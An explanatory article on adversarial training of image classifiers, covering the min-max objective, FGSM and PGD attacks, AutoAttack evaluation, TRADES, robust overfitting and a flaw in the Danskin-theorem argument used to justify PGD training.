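# Adversarial training as a min-max problem: compute cost, robust overfitting and early stopping

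## What are adversarial examples, and what does it mean to train against them?

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model, usually an image classifier, to stay accurate when an attacker has slightly altered the input to cause a mistake. During training, an attack algorithm changes each image, within a fixed limit, in the way that most worsens the current model's performance, and the model then learns from the altered images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) note in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that most researchers regard the method as one of the strongest practical defences. However, it takes several times as much computation as ordinary training, and the model's robustness often declines if training runs for long.

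### How an image classifier learns

An image classifier takes an image x, stored as a list of numbers, and returns a score for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. In a neural network, the scores also depend on the weights θ, which are adjustable numbers, often millions of them. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how wrong the scores are for an image x whose correct label is y. The usual choice is cross-entropy. The network converts its scores into probabilities, and the loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class. This loss is zero when p is 1, about 0.7 when p is one half, and grows without limit as p approaches zero.

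Adversarial training uses two gradients of the loss, each of which is a list of slopes. The gradient with respect to the weights, ∇θ L, gives the change in the loss if each weight moves a little while the image stays fixed. Training uses it to lower the loss. The gradient with respect to the input, ∇x L, gives the change in the loss if each pixel value moves a little while the weights stay fixed, and an attacker uses it to raise the loss. Computing either one takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, so each gradient that an attack uses takes roughly as much compute as an ordinary training step.

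Stochastic gradient descent is the standard training algorithm. It takes a small batch of training images, averages their weight gradients and moves the weights a short distance in the opposite direction. The learning rate sets that distance, and one pass through the whole training set is an epoch. Practitioners usually start with a high learning rate and cut it later, which is called learning-rate decay. Rice and colleagues cut theirs after 100 and 150 epochs. Practitioners also save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. They keep two sets of images out of training, a validation set for decisions such as which checkpoint to keep and a test set for the final score. Making those decisions on the test set biases the final score slightly upward.

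A model overfits when it keeps improving on its training images while getting worse on new ones. Textbook remedies include a penalty on large weights and early stopping, which means ending the run when the validation loss starts to rise. Deep learning practitioners had good reason to neglect early stopping. Large networks can reach zero error on the training set, in effect memorising it, and still classify new images well, and their test performance typically keeps improving after that point. Researchers also found that as networks get bigger, test error falls, rises around the size at which the network can only just fit its training data, and then falls again, a pattern they named double descent. The practical advice was therefore to use a very large network and train it for as long as possible. Many people do save the best checkpoint, but Rice and colleagues point out that in ordinary training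 it tends to come at the end. In adversarial training, by contrast, accuracy under attack on new images can fall for much of a long run, which is called robust overfitting.

Most of the evidence comes from four public image datasets. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, according to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 classes, with far fewer images per class. SVHN contains digits cropped from photographs of house numbers, and the catalogue of the TensorFlow software library lists 73,257 training images, 26,032 test images and 531,131 extra images. ImageNet has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Early work also used MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits.

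### What the attacker may change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a model gets it wrong. The limit is a perturbation set, which contains every change δ that the attacker may add to the image. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, gives the usual definition, in which δ is a successful attack on an image x with label y if δ belongs to the set and the highest-scoring class for x + δ is no longer y. The set has to be small enough that the correct label stays the same, because otherwise the classifier would be right to change its answer.

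Most papers limit the change to an image in one of two ways. The ℓ∞ limit caps the change to each pixel value at a radius ε. The ℓ2 limit caps the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values.

The usual ℓ∞ radius on CIFAR-10 is 8/255. Each image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel, stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255. The attacker may change all of them at once, each by up to 8 levels, or about 3% of the range, so a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128.

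The usual ℓ2 radius is 0.5, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. An attacker could change a single value by half its range or change every value equally, by only about 2.3 levels. A change of 8 levels to every value has a Euclidean length of about 1.74. The ℓ2 limit at this radius is the weaker threat, and models lose less accuracy defending against it. For ImageNet, the usual choice is ℓ∞ with a radius of 4/255.

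A threat model must also state what the attacker knows. Research on adversarial training mostly assumes a white-box attacker, who has the network's weights and can therefore compute gradients. A black-box attacker doesn't have the weights, so must query the network or use adversarial examples made for a similar one. Under either assumption, limits on the size of the change don't cover everything a real attacker might do, such as rotating an image or shifting its colours. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small ℓ∞ and ℓ2 changes necessary but not sufficient.

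### One-step attacks and the first defences

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used a general-purpose optimiser (L-BFGS) to search for the smallest change that would make a network assign an image to a particular wrong class, and found a barely visible one for every image they tried. On MNIST, tailored changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a small network's accuracy to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits hardly readable, still left about half of them correctly classified. Other networks, including some trained on entirely different images, also misclassified many of the adversarial examples, so the weakness was not specific to one training run.

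Szegedy and colleagues also trained networks on such examples. A small MNIST network trained this way had a test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a similar network that used only a penalty on large weights. Both figures are for ordinary digits, not adversarial ones, and the L-BFGS search was too slow for anyone to take the idea much further.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, removed most of the expense. Close to a given image, one can approximate the loss by a straight line:

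L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + δ · ∇x L(θ, x, y)

If no value may move by more than ε, the right-hand side is largest when every value moves by the full ε, upward where the slope is positive and downward where it is negative. The result is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇x L(θ, x, y))

The fast gradient sign method needs only one gradient of the loss with respect to the input. It changes each input value by ε. Under a linear approximation, this raises the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute slopes, so thousands of tiny changes can add up to a large effect.

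Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. Measurements in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) count against this explanation. Along straight lines away from an image, networks were markedly more non-linear in the FGSM direction than in random ones. FGSM is still useful, because it only requires that its step usually raise the loss.

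FGSM takes little compute, which made adversarial training practical. Goodfellow and colleagues minimized the average of the loss on each original image and the loss on its FGSM version. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, the error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained on images with random noise of the same maximum size still got 86% to 90% of FGSM examples wrong. The team used validation error on attacked digits to decide when to stop training, because validation error on unaltered digits had gone flat while error on attacked digits had not.

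Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied the method to ImageNet. They replaced half of every batch with one-step adversarial examples, made with a variant of FGSM that pushes an image towards the class with the lowest predicted probability. With a radius of 8/255, an ordinary network classified 27.2% of attacked images correctly. The adversarially trained network classified 74.5% correctly, close to its 77.6% on unaltered images. But when the attack took ten steps of one pixel level each and recomputed the gradient at each step, the trained network's accuracy dropped to 3.0%, barely above the undefended network's 1.8%.

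The failure makes sense because a one-step attack measures the slope of the loss only once, at the original image, and then jumps straight to the edge of the perturbation set. Training against it rewards a network for classifying the point where it lands correctly, but the loss may be much higher elsewhere in the set. An attack that takes small steps can reach those points because it measures the slope again at each step.

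One-step examples are also predictable. Kurakin and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples could score higher on FGSM images than on clean ones. They called this label leaking, because FGSM uses the correct label to compute the change, so the change contains information about the label. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) saw similar overfitting to FGSM on CIFAR-10, in networks that had no robustness to projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small gradient steps. At smaller radii, the loss is often close enough to linear that one step does nearly as well as many.

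The natural response is to train on multi-step examples. Kurakin and colleagues tried this on ImageNet, saw no benefit, and suspected that they needed much larger models. Mądry and colleagues later succeeded on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and their version became the standard.

### Why a robust accuracy needs the name of an attack

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy, strictly defined, is the share that it classifies correctly under every change in the perturbation set. In general, nobody can compute that figure for a large network; the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Researchers instead run an attack and measure the share of images on which it fails. Some of those images may have adversarial examples that the attack missed, so the measured share is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weak attack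 can make a model seem more robust than it is.

Robust accuracy depends on the attack used to measure it, so a figure is ambiguous if the attack isn't named. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. At a radius of 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps.

AutoAttack is meant to be a common test of robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built it from four attacks that need no tuning by the user. Two are versions of PGD that use different losses and automatically shorten their steps when progress stalls. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction, and the fourth is a black-box random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks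 fail on it.

Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 published models that had no random component. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one, and the gap exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them. The Mądry network's robust accuracy fell only from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%, but another defence fell from 66.9% to 26.93%. A third fell from 31.4% to 0%, although one of AutoAttack's four attacks, run alone, gave a robust accuracy of 89.48%.

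Discrepancies that large can arise even when a network is not robust. If the network gives the correct class a probability extremely close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero and a gradient attack has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on one network by dividing all its scores by a constant. This changed none of its predictions, but PGD then found many more adversarial examples.

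*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack's changes to images at 8/255 are unrealistically strong, since even simple detectors can spot them almost perfectly, and that results on tiny images may not carry over to larger ones. This is a fair objection to using the scores to measure security in deployment, but it matters less here, where the scores are mainly used to compare two ways of training the same network. AutoAttack is much slower than a short PGD run, so experimenters often use both. For example, *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) runs ten-step PGD on validation images after every epoch to choose a checkpoint, and AutoAttack on the full test set at the end.

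An undefended network has no robustness by this measure. The RobustBench leaderboard includes an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The most robust CIFAR-10 model surveyed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reaches 75.28% under the same attack. Its clean accuracy is 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier.

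## What is the min-max objective, and how does projected gradient descent approximate it?

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on unaltered images small. Mądry and colleagues kept the average but replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss that an attacker could cause within the perturbation set S:

min over θ of ρ(θ), where ρ(θ) = E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

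The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed change δ that most increases the loss on one image x with label y, while the weights θ stay fixed. E is the average over all the images and labels that the classifier might meet, though in practice training uses the average over the training set instead. The outer minimisation is the problem of finding the weights that make this average worst-case loss as small as possible. Researchers call such a nested objective a min-max or saddle-point problem.

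The attacker acts after the weights are set, knows them, and may change each image differently. Weights that withstand a fixed set of adversarial examples, such as ones made for an earlier version of the network, can therefore still have a large ρ(θ), so adversarial training has to keep making new examples as the weights change.

The statistician Abraham Wald studied min-max problems in the 1930s and 1940s, looking for decision rules that minimise the maximum risk. Robust optimisation later became a field of its own, which studies how to make good decisions when a problem's data may lie anywhere in a given set. In 2015, two groups wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem, but they regarded the inner problem as difficult and used one-step attacks. One of them reported 70% accuracy at a radius of 0.7, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that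 no classifier could be that robust, because an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey.

### What a small value would guarantee

A network that misclassifies an image gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so its cross-entropy loss on that image is at least log 2, or about 0.693. If the worst-case loss on an image is below 0.693, no change in the perturbation set can make the network misclassify it. The average worst-case loss, ρ(θ), gives a weaker guarantee, that an attacker can get at most a fraction ρ(θ)/0.693 of the images misclassified. An average of 0.07, for example, would mean a robust error of about 10% or less.

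The guarantee covers every attack that stays within the perturbation set, including attacks not yet invented, which is the formulation's main advantage over defences built against particular attacks. But it depends on knowing the true maximum loss for each image, and a search that stops short of the maximum underestimates it. It also depends on the average of these maximum losses over new images, which may be higher than the average over the training set. The guarantee does not extend beyond the perturbation set. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network at a radius of 0.3, and its accuracy dropped sharply when they allowed slightly larger perturbations.

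### PGD training, line by line

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the usual way to approximate the inner maximum. For an ℓ∞ limit of radius ε, training on one batch of images goes as follows:

1. Random start: for each image, draw every value of δ at random between −ε and ε.
2. Gradient: compute g = ∇x L(θ, x + δ, y), the slope of the loss at the altered image.
3. Step: replace δ with δ + α · sign(g), where α is the step size.
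4. Projection: set any value of δ above ε to ε and any value below −ε to −ε, then clip x + δ to the range of valid pixel values.
5. Repetition: go through lines 2 to 4 K times in all.
6. Weight update: average ∇θ L(θ, x + δ, y) over the batch and move the weights a short distance in the opposite direction.

The weights stay fixed during the first five lines, and the altered images stay fixed during the last. The network trains only on the altered images, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues mixed them with originals. Adversarial training takes extra compute because each step of the attack needs its own gradient. Danskin's theorem supports using the gradient in the last line if the attack has found the exact maximum.

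The method is called descent because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative. Taking the sign of the gradient moves every pixel value by the same amount regardless of the gradient's size, which makes α easier to choose. Under an ℓ2 limit, the attack instead moves a fixed distance along the gradient, and the projection shrinks δ to length ε if it is longer. FGSM is the special case with no random start, one step and α = ε.

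On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a radius of 8 pixel levels and 7 steps of 2 levels each. Seven such steps can move a pixel value 14 levels, nearly the full 16-level width of the allowed range. Ten steps of about the same size are also common. Each image gets a new random starting point every epoch, which partly substitutes for running the attack on it several times. The recipe has changed little since. In *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training*, Yi, Lai and Li (2026) still describe this objective and attack as standard adversarial training, and propose a method to recover some of the clean accuracy it loses.

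### A case worked by hand

For example, a linear classifier with two inputs and weights w = (2, −1) predicts the class +1 when w · x is positive. The point x = (0.3, 0.1) has the label y = +1. Its margin, y(w · x), is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, which is positive, so the classifier labels it correctly. The logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, is log(1 + e^(−margin)), or 0.474.

The attacker may change each input by at most ε = 0.1 and takes steps of 0.04. The loss falls as the margin rises, so its gradient with respect to x points in the direction of −w, and its signs are (−1, +1). Starting from δ = (0, 0), for simplicity, the attack goes like this:

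| Step | δ before projection | δ after projection | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.474 |
| 1 | (−0.04, 0.04) | (−0.04, 0.04) | 0.38 | 0.521 |
| 2 | (−0.08, 0.08) | (−0.08, 0.08) | 0.26 | 0.572 |
| 3 | (−0.12, 0.12) | (−0.10, 0.10) | 0.20 | 0.598 |

The third step overshoots, and the projection brings it back to the corner of the square. Further steps change nothing.

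This is the exact worst case. With a change δ = (δ1, δ2), the margin is 0.5 + 2δ1 − δ2, and its lowest value within the limit is 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.2. In general, an attacker can lower the margin of a linear classifier by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.1 × 3. The gradient has the same signs everywhere, so every step moves toward the same corner. PGD would reach it in at most five steps from any starting point in the square, and FGSM would reach it in a single step.

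The next step is to update the weights, here with a learning rate of 1, which is far higher than usual but keeps the numbers readable. Updating on the altered point (0.2, 0.2) changes the weights to about (2.09, −0.91) and raises the worst-case margin from 0.2 to 0.236. An ordinary update on the original point would have changed them to about (2.11, −0.96), for a worst-case margin of 0.230. The ordinary update gives a slightly better margin on the original point, 0.538 against 0.536, but it also raises the sum of the absolute weights, which lets the attacker reduce the margin by more.

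### Why a deep network gives no such certainty

Because the gradient of a deep network changes from point to point, PGD may climb to a local maximum of the loss while a higher one lies elsewhere in the perturbation set, and it gives no indication of which it has reached. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, criticize it for returning a solution without any measure of its quality. They ran AutoAttack's version of PGD for up to 500 steps on 88 CIFAR-10 images. The step at which it found its highest loss varied greatly between images, and the usual limit of 100 steps often ended the search too early. Attacks used in training typically take ten steps or fewer.

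More PGD steps don't necessarily help if the step size is wrong. Croce and Hein ran 1,000 steps of PGD with momentum on several adversarially trained networks, at seven fixed step sizes. The runs tended to level off at a lower loss than AutoAttack's self-adjusting version of PGD did.

Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point of PGD matters in practice. They ran PGD from many random points around the same image, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The loss rose in a similar way from every start and soon levelled off. For a few images they used 100,000 starting points, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. These final losses were much lower for the adversarially trained networks.

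The runs ended at different points, about as far apart as random points in the perturbation set would be expected to be, and the perturbations were nearly at right angles to one another. Along a straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. The loss therefore had many separate maxima of similar height. Some lay in directions where the loss initially decreased from the original image, so a one-step attack would have moved away from them.

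From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss with respect to the input will find much higher maxima than PGD does. If that is right, a network that resists PGD should resist all such "first-order" attacks. They compared the restriction to first-order attacks with the usual assumption in cryptography that an attacker has limited computing time.

The experiment is good evidence that PGD's final loss depends little on where it starts. It is weaker evidence that the final loss is close to the true maximum, because all 100,000 runs used the same method and could all have missed the same isolated peak, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledged. Even when two runs reach similar losses, one may cause a misclassification and the other may not, because a small difference in loss can change the prediction near the decision boundary. Robust accuracy counts an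 image as correct only if no run gets it misclassified, so adding runs can lower it. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, going from one run of 40-step PGD to 20 runs lowered the measured accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4%.

### How much network capacity matters

Even a perfect solution to the min-max problem may have a high worst-case loss if the network is too small to do well on every point of every perturbation set. For example, suppose a straight line separates two groups of points, and a square around each point represents the changes an attacker may make. The line may cut through some of the squares, and a boundary that avoids them all may have to bend a lot. A robust classifier therefore needs more capacity, roughly the ability to represent complicated boundaries, than one that only has to classify the original points correctly.

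Mądry and colleagues tested this on MNIST by starting with a tiny network and repeatedly doubling its size. The smallest networks learned to classify unaltered digits when trained on them, but learned nothing useful when trained against PGD, and ended up predicting the same class for every image. As the networks grew, the worst-case loss fell. On CIFAR-10 the team compared a standard residual network with one whose layers were ten times as wide, and trained each in three ways:

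| Network | Trained on | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | unaltered images | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Standard | FGSM examples | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Standard | PGD-7 examples | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide | unaltered images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD-7 examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

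On CIFAR-10, the choice of training attack affected robustness far more than the width of the network did. Among the networks trained on PGD examples, the extra width added 7.9 percentage points of clean accuracy but only 2.1 points of accuracy under PGD-20, so the larger network mostly reduced the loss of clean accuracy caused by adversarial training.

### The 2017 results and what later attacks did to them

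The 2017 paper's main CIFAR-10 result comes from the wide network in the last row of the table. A black-box attack using PGD examples made for an independently trained copy reduced the network's accuracy only to 64.2%. The MNIST network, trained with 40 steps of 0.01 at a radius of 0.3, correctly classified 98.8% of unaltered digits and 89.3% of digits under the paper's strongest attack, which ran 100 steps of PGD from each of 20 random starts.

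MNIST is a special case. When Mądry and colleagues inspected the robust network, they found that it used only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer, each with a single non-zero weight. In effect, the layer made three copies of the image and set every pixel below a threshold to zero, which removed small changes to dark pixels before they reached the rest of the network. Thresholding suits digits, whose pixels are mostly near black or near white, but it does not carry over to colour photographs. When the team built such features into networks by hand, without adversarial training, PGD still fooled the networks on every test image.

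The group invited others to attack its networks and kept public tables of the results. These networks were trained separately from those in the paper, so their starting figures differ slightly. In the *cifar10 challenge* (2017), ten random restarts lowered accuracy under 20-step PGD from 47.04% to 45.21%, and another attack lowered it to 44.71%, both in August 2018. The second result was already close to the 44.04% that AutoAttack later reached. In the *mnist challenge* (2017), accuracy was 92.52% under one run of 100-step PGD and 89.62% with 50 restarts. The best attack submitted before the challenge closed, in 2021, lowered it to 88.00%.

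Four years of stronger attacks therefore lowered the MNIST accuracy with restarts by about 1.6 points, and AutoAttack lowered the CIFAR-10 accuracy by 3 points. The conjecture about first-order attacks held up fairly well for these networks, since gradient attacks with better starting points or different losses beat plain PGD, but not by much. On MNIST, the most successful of AutoAttack's four attacks was the random search, which uses no gradients. By itself it reduced accuracy to 88.56%, compared with 90.57% for the best gradient attack. The thresholds in the first layer are a plausible reason, since the gradient is zero at a pixel below the threshold even when a larger change would cross it.

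Most other defences of the time fared much worse than adversarial training. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference that year, all meant to withstand white-box attackers. It found that seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or numerically useless, which stopped gradient attacks without removing the adversarial examples, an effect called gradient masking. Adversarial training survived, and most of the strongest defences since then have been variations on it.

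The 2017 CIFAR-10 network is now a historical baseline, ranking 79th of 99 entries in an April 2026 copy of the RobustBench leaderboard. The top entry, trained with an additional 300 million synthetic images, has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. AutoAttack's figures sometimes need correcting. Bunzel's survey lists one model at 75.28%, but an attack adapted to the model's design lowered its accuracy to 73.10%, which puts it second on the leaderboard.

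### TRADES, the main variant

Mądry's objective has no separate term for unaltered images, so it gives no direct control over how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits the robust error into two parts. The natural error is the share of unaltered images that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that are close enough to its decision boundary for an allowed change to move them across.

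Minimizing natural error can conflict with minimizing robust error. Zhang and colleagues imagined points spread evenly along a line, with labels that alternate between stretches of length ε. A classifier that follows the labels exactly has a natural error of zero, but an attacker can push any point across a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong on half the points, and an attacker can't change its answers, so its robust error is also 50%.

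Their method, TRADES, has a term for each kind of error:

min over θ of E [ CE(f(x), y) + β · max over δ in S of KL(f(x), f(x + δ)) ]

Here f(x) is the list of class probabilities that the network gives for x, and CE is the cross-entropy loss on the unaltered image. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two lists of probabilities p and q are. It is the sum of p_i · log(p_i / q_i) over the classes, and is zero when the lists are identical. The attacker therefore tries to change the network's output as much as possible, whatever the correct label is. The weight β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, sets how much a stable output counts relative to a correct one.

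TRADES runs PGD on the KL term, starting from the image plus a very small amount of Gaussian noise. The noise is necessary because the two outputs are identical at the unaltered image, so the divergence is at its minimum, its gradient is zero, and an attack starting there would never move. The KL term doesn't use the label, so it can also use unlabelled images.

Raising β trades clean accuracy for robustness, as intended. On CIFAR-10 with a smaller network, going from β = 0.1 to β = 5 lowered clean accuracy from 91.31% to 81.72% and raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 26.53% to 50.64%. With a wide network and β = 6, Zhang and colleagues reached 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% under the same kind of attack, compared with 47.04% for Mądry's released network. AutoAttack lowered the TRADES figure to 53.08%, still about 9 points above Mądry's network under that attack. The new objective may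 not account for all of that lead, because Rice and colleagues later reached 53.42% under AutoAttack with Mądry's objective by training a larger network and keeping an early checkpoint.

TRADES can also fail in a way that its own attack does not detect. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained networks on CIFAR-100 with identical settings and different random seeds. One run had 24.41% accuracy under 10-step PGD and 20.27% under AutoAttack, an ordinary gap. Another had 28.72% under PGD but only 10.42% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack's gradient-free random search alone lowered the second network's accuracy to 12.15%, a sign of gradient masking. The loss around its images had become so jagged that PGD struggled to increase it. In some epochs of such a run, the network classified attacked training images more accurately than unaltered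 ones, so the inner search was no longer finding near-worst-case perturbations.

How often masking occurred depended heavily on β and the batch size. With β = 3 and a learning rate of 0.1, Li and colleagues found it in all ten runs with batches of 128 images, in seven of ten with batches of 256, and in none with batches of 512. With β = 6, the value used for the main TRADES results, they found it in one of ten runs with batches of 128 and in none with larger batches.

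## Does training on these examples solve the min-max problem?

Each weight update in adversarial training uses the gradient of the loss at the perturbations PGD has just found, holding them fixed even though the attacker will look for new ones once the weights change. A step that lowers the loss on the current adversarial examples might therefore raise it elsewhere in the perturbation set, enough to increase the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues used a classic theorem to argue that the update reduces the worst-case loss, but their argument contains an error.

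### Danskin's theorem

For one image x with label y, let g(θ, δ) = L(θ, x + δ, y) be the loss under a perturbation δ, and let φ(θ) be the highest value of g over the perturbation set S. Training needs a direction in which φ falls. A theorem that John Danskin published in 1966 gives the slope of φ when the weights start to move in a direction h:

φ′(θ; h) = max over δ in S*(θ) of h · ∇θ g(θ, δ)

S*(θ) is the set of all perturbations that reach the maximum at the current weights. The theorem requires S to be closed and bounded, and the gradient ∇θ g to exist and be continuous in θ and δ.

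If only one perturbation reaches the maximum, φ has an ordinary gradient, equal to the gradient of the loss at that perturbation. The attacker's best choice may shift as the weights move, but to a first approximation the shift doesn't affect φ, so it is right to move the weights against the gradient at the worst-case example.

Mądry and colleagues drew a stronger corollary, that φ falls along the negative of the gradient at any one maximiser, as long as that gradient isn't zero. Their proof sets h equal to the gradient. The slope of φ along h is the largest dot product of h with the gradient at any maximiser, so it is at least h · h, which is positive, and φ rises along h. They then conclude that φ falls along −h. This would follow if φ were smooth, because the slope of a smooth function changes sign when the direction is reversed. But a maximum of several functions can have kinks, and at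 a kink it can rise in both directions, as |θ| does at zero.

Mądry and colleagues did acknowledge two other gaps between the theorem and real networks. Most networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, and many use max-pooling, which keeps the largest of a few neighbouring values. Both make the gradient jump at certain points. They argued that these points make up a vanishingly small part of the space, so training should never land on one.

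The other gap is that PGD finds local maxima, while the theorem applies to global ones. The argument for using local maxima anyway was that each is the global maximum of some smaller region S′ around it, so the update makes progress against an attacker confined to S′. This is true if the maximum is unique within S′, but the loss could still be higher elsewhere in the perturbation set.

### What goes wrong when perturbations tie

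A case with two weights and two perturbations is enough to break the corollary. Suppose that, apart from a constant, the losses under the two perturbations are θ₁ + 2θ₂ and θ₁ − 2θ₂, so that

φ(θ) = max(θ₁ + 2θ₂, θ₁ − 2θ₂)

At θ = (0, 0) the two perturbations give the same loss, with gradients (1, 2) and (1, −2). A step of size t against the first gradient moves θ to (−t, −2t). The first loss falls to −5t, but the second rises to 3t, so φ rises from 0 to 3t. This happens for every positive t, so a lower learning rate doesn't help. Moving θ to (−t, 0) instead lowers both losses, and therefore φ, to −t.

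Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) identified the error and gave a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. Cevher, one of the team, used an even simpler one in the lecture slides *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*. The loss is θδ with δ between −1 and 1, so φ is |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ is a maximiser. If the attacker picks δ = 1, the gradient is 1, and the update moves the weight away from its best value.

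Whether this matters depends on how often perturbations tie for the highest loss. Exact ties should be rare at randomly chosen weights, since φ has an ordinary gradient almost everywhere. But training tends to produce ties, because it lowers the highest loss until another perturbation's loss matches it. The slides also plot the distances between perturbations that an attack found from different starting points. The perturbations were far apart but had similar losses, much as in Mądry and colleagues' experiments.

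A step can also fail to reduce φ when the losses are nearly tied. If the first loss in the example starts 0.03 ahead, it is the only maximiser, and Danskin's theorem guarantees descent, but only if the step is short enough. Any step with t above 0.01 still raises φ, because the second loss overtakes the first.

The example also suggests why training might work anyway. After the bad first step, the second perturbation has the higher loss, so a new attack finds it. A step of the same size against its gradient, (1, −2), takes the weights from (−t, −2t) to (−2t, 0), where φ is −2t, lower than at the start. Two steps along the ideal direction would have reached the same point. Errors aren't guaranteed to cancel this neatly in a deep network, but standard adversarial training helps by running a new attack before every update.

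### A corrected direction, and its results

Danskin's formula also gives a better direction, the one whose worst slope across all the maximisers is lowest. In the example, this is (−1, 0). Latorre and colleagues used this idea to build a training method called Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi).

Latorre and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with smooth units in place of ReLUs and without batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network using the statistics of each batch. They found that DDi raised robustness faster than PGD training early in the run and was more stable. PGD training did better in networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation, which practitioners normally use. Latorre and colleagues wrote that current theory could not explain this.

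Later results with text classifiers were worse for DDi. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) trained models to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then attacked them by substituting words in the reviews. Under one attack, accuracy was 17.8% for an ordinary model and 56.5% for a DDi model. The researchers then searched for adversarial texts again, this time dividing the DDi model's scores by a constant chosen to make its confidence more realistic. Those texts reduced the unmodified DDi model's accuracy to 18.4%.

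Raina and colleagues, who include Cevher, traced the apparent gain to a step in DDi that rescales the gradient to a standard length. This made the models so overconfident that attacks had little signal to follow. Adding the same rescaling to ordinary training, with no adversarial examples, raised accuracy under attack to 47.2%, but this fell to 18.8% once the attackers corrected for the overconfidence. These experiments used text, where attacks differ a lot from small changes to pixels, so they don't refute the CIFAR-10 results. Still, a faster rise in measured robustness is weak support for DDi unless the evaluation rules out gradient masking.

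The corollary is therefore wrong, but nobody in this exchange showed that the error makes standard image classifiers much less robust. The strongest evidence for the corrected method comes from networks that few people would use.

### A min-max solution need not be an equilibrium

Papers on adversarial training often call it a saddle-point problem or a zero-sum game, which can suggest that the solution is a point of balance between attacker and defender. A Nash equilibrium is a pair (θ*, δ*) in which neither player can do better by changing only their own choice:

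g(θ*, δ) ≤ g(θ*, δ*) ≤ g(θ, δ*) for every allowed δ and every θ

In the strict sense, a saddle point is an equilibrium. A min-max solution only has to minimize the worst-case loss, and it can exist when no equilibrium does.

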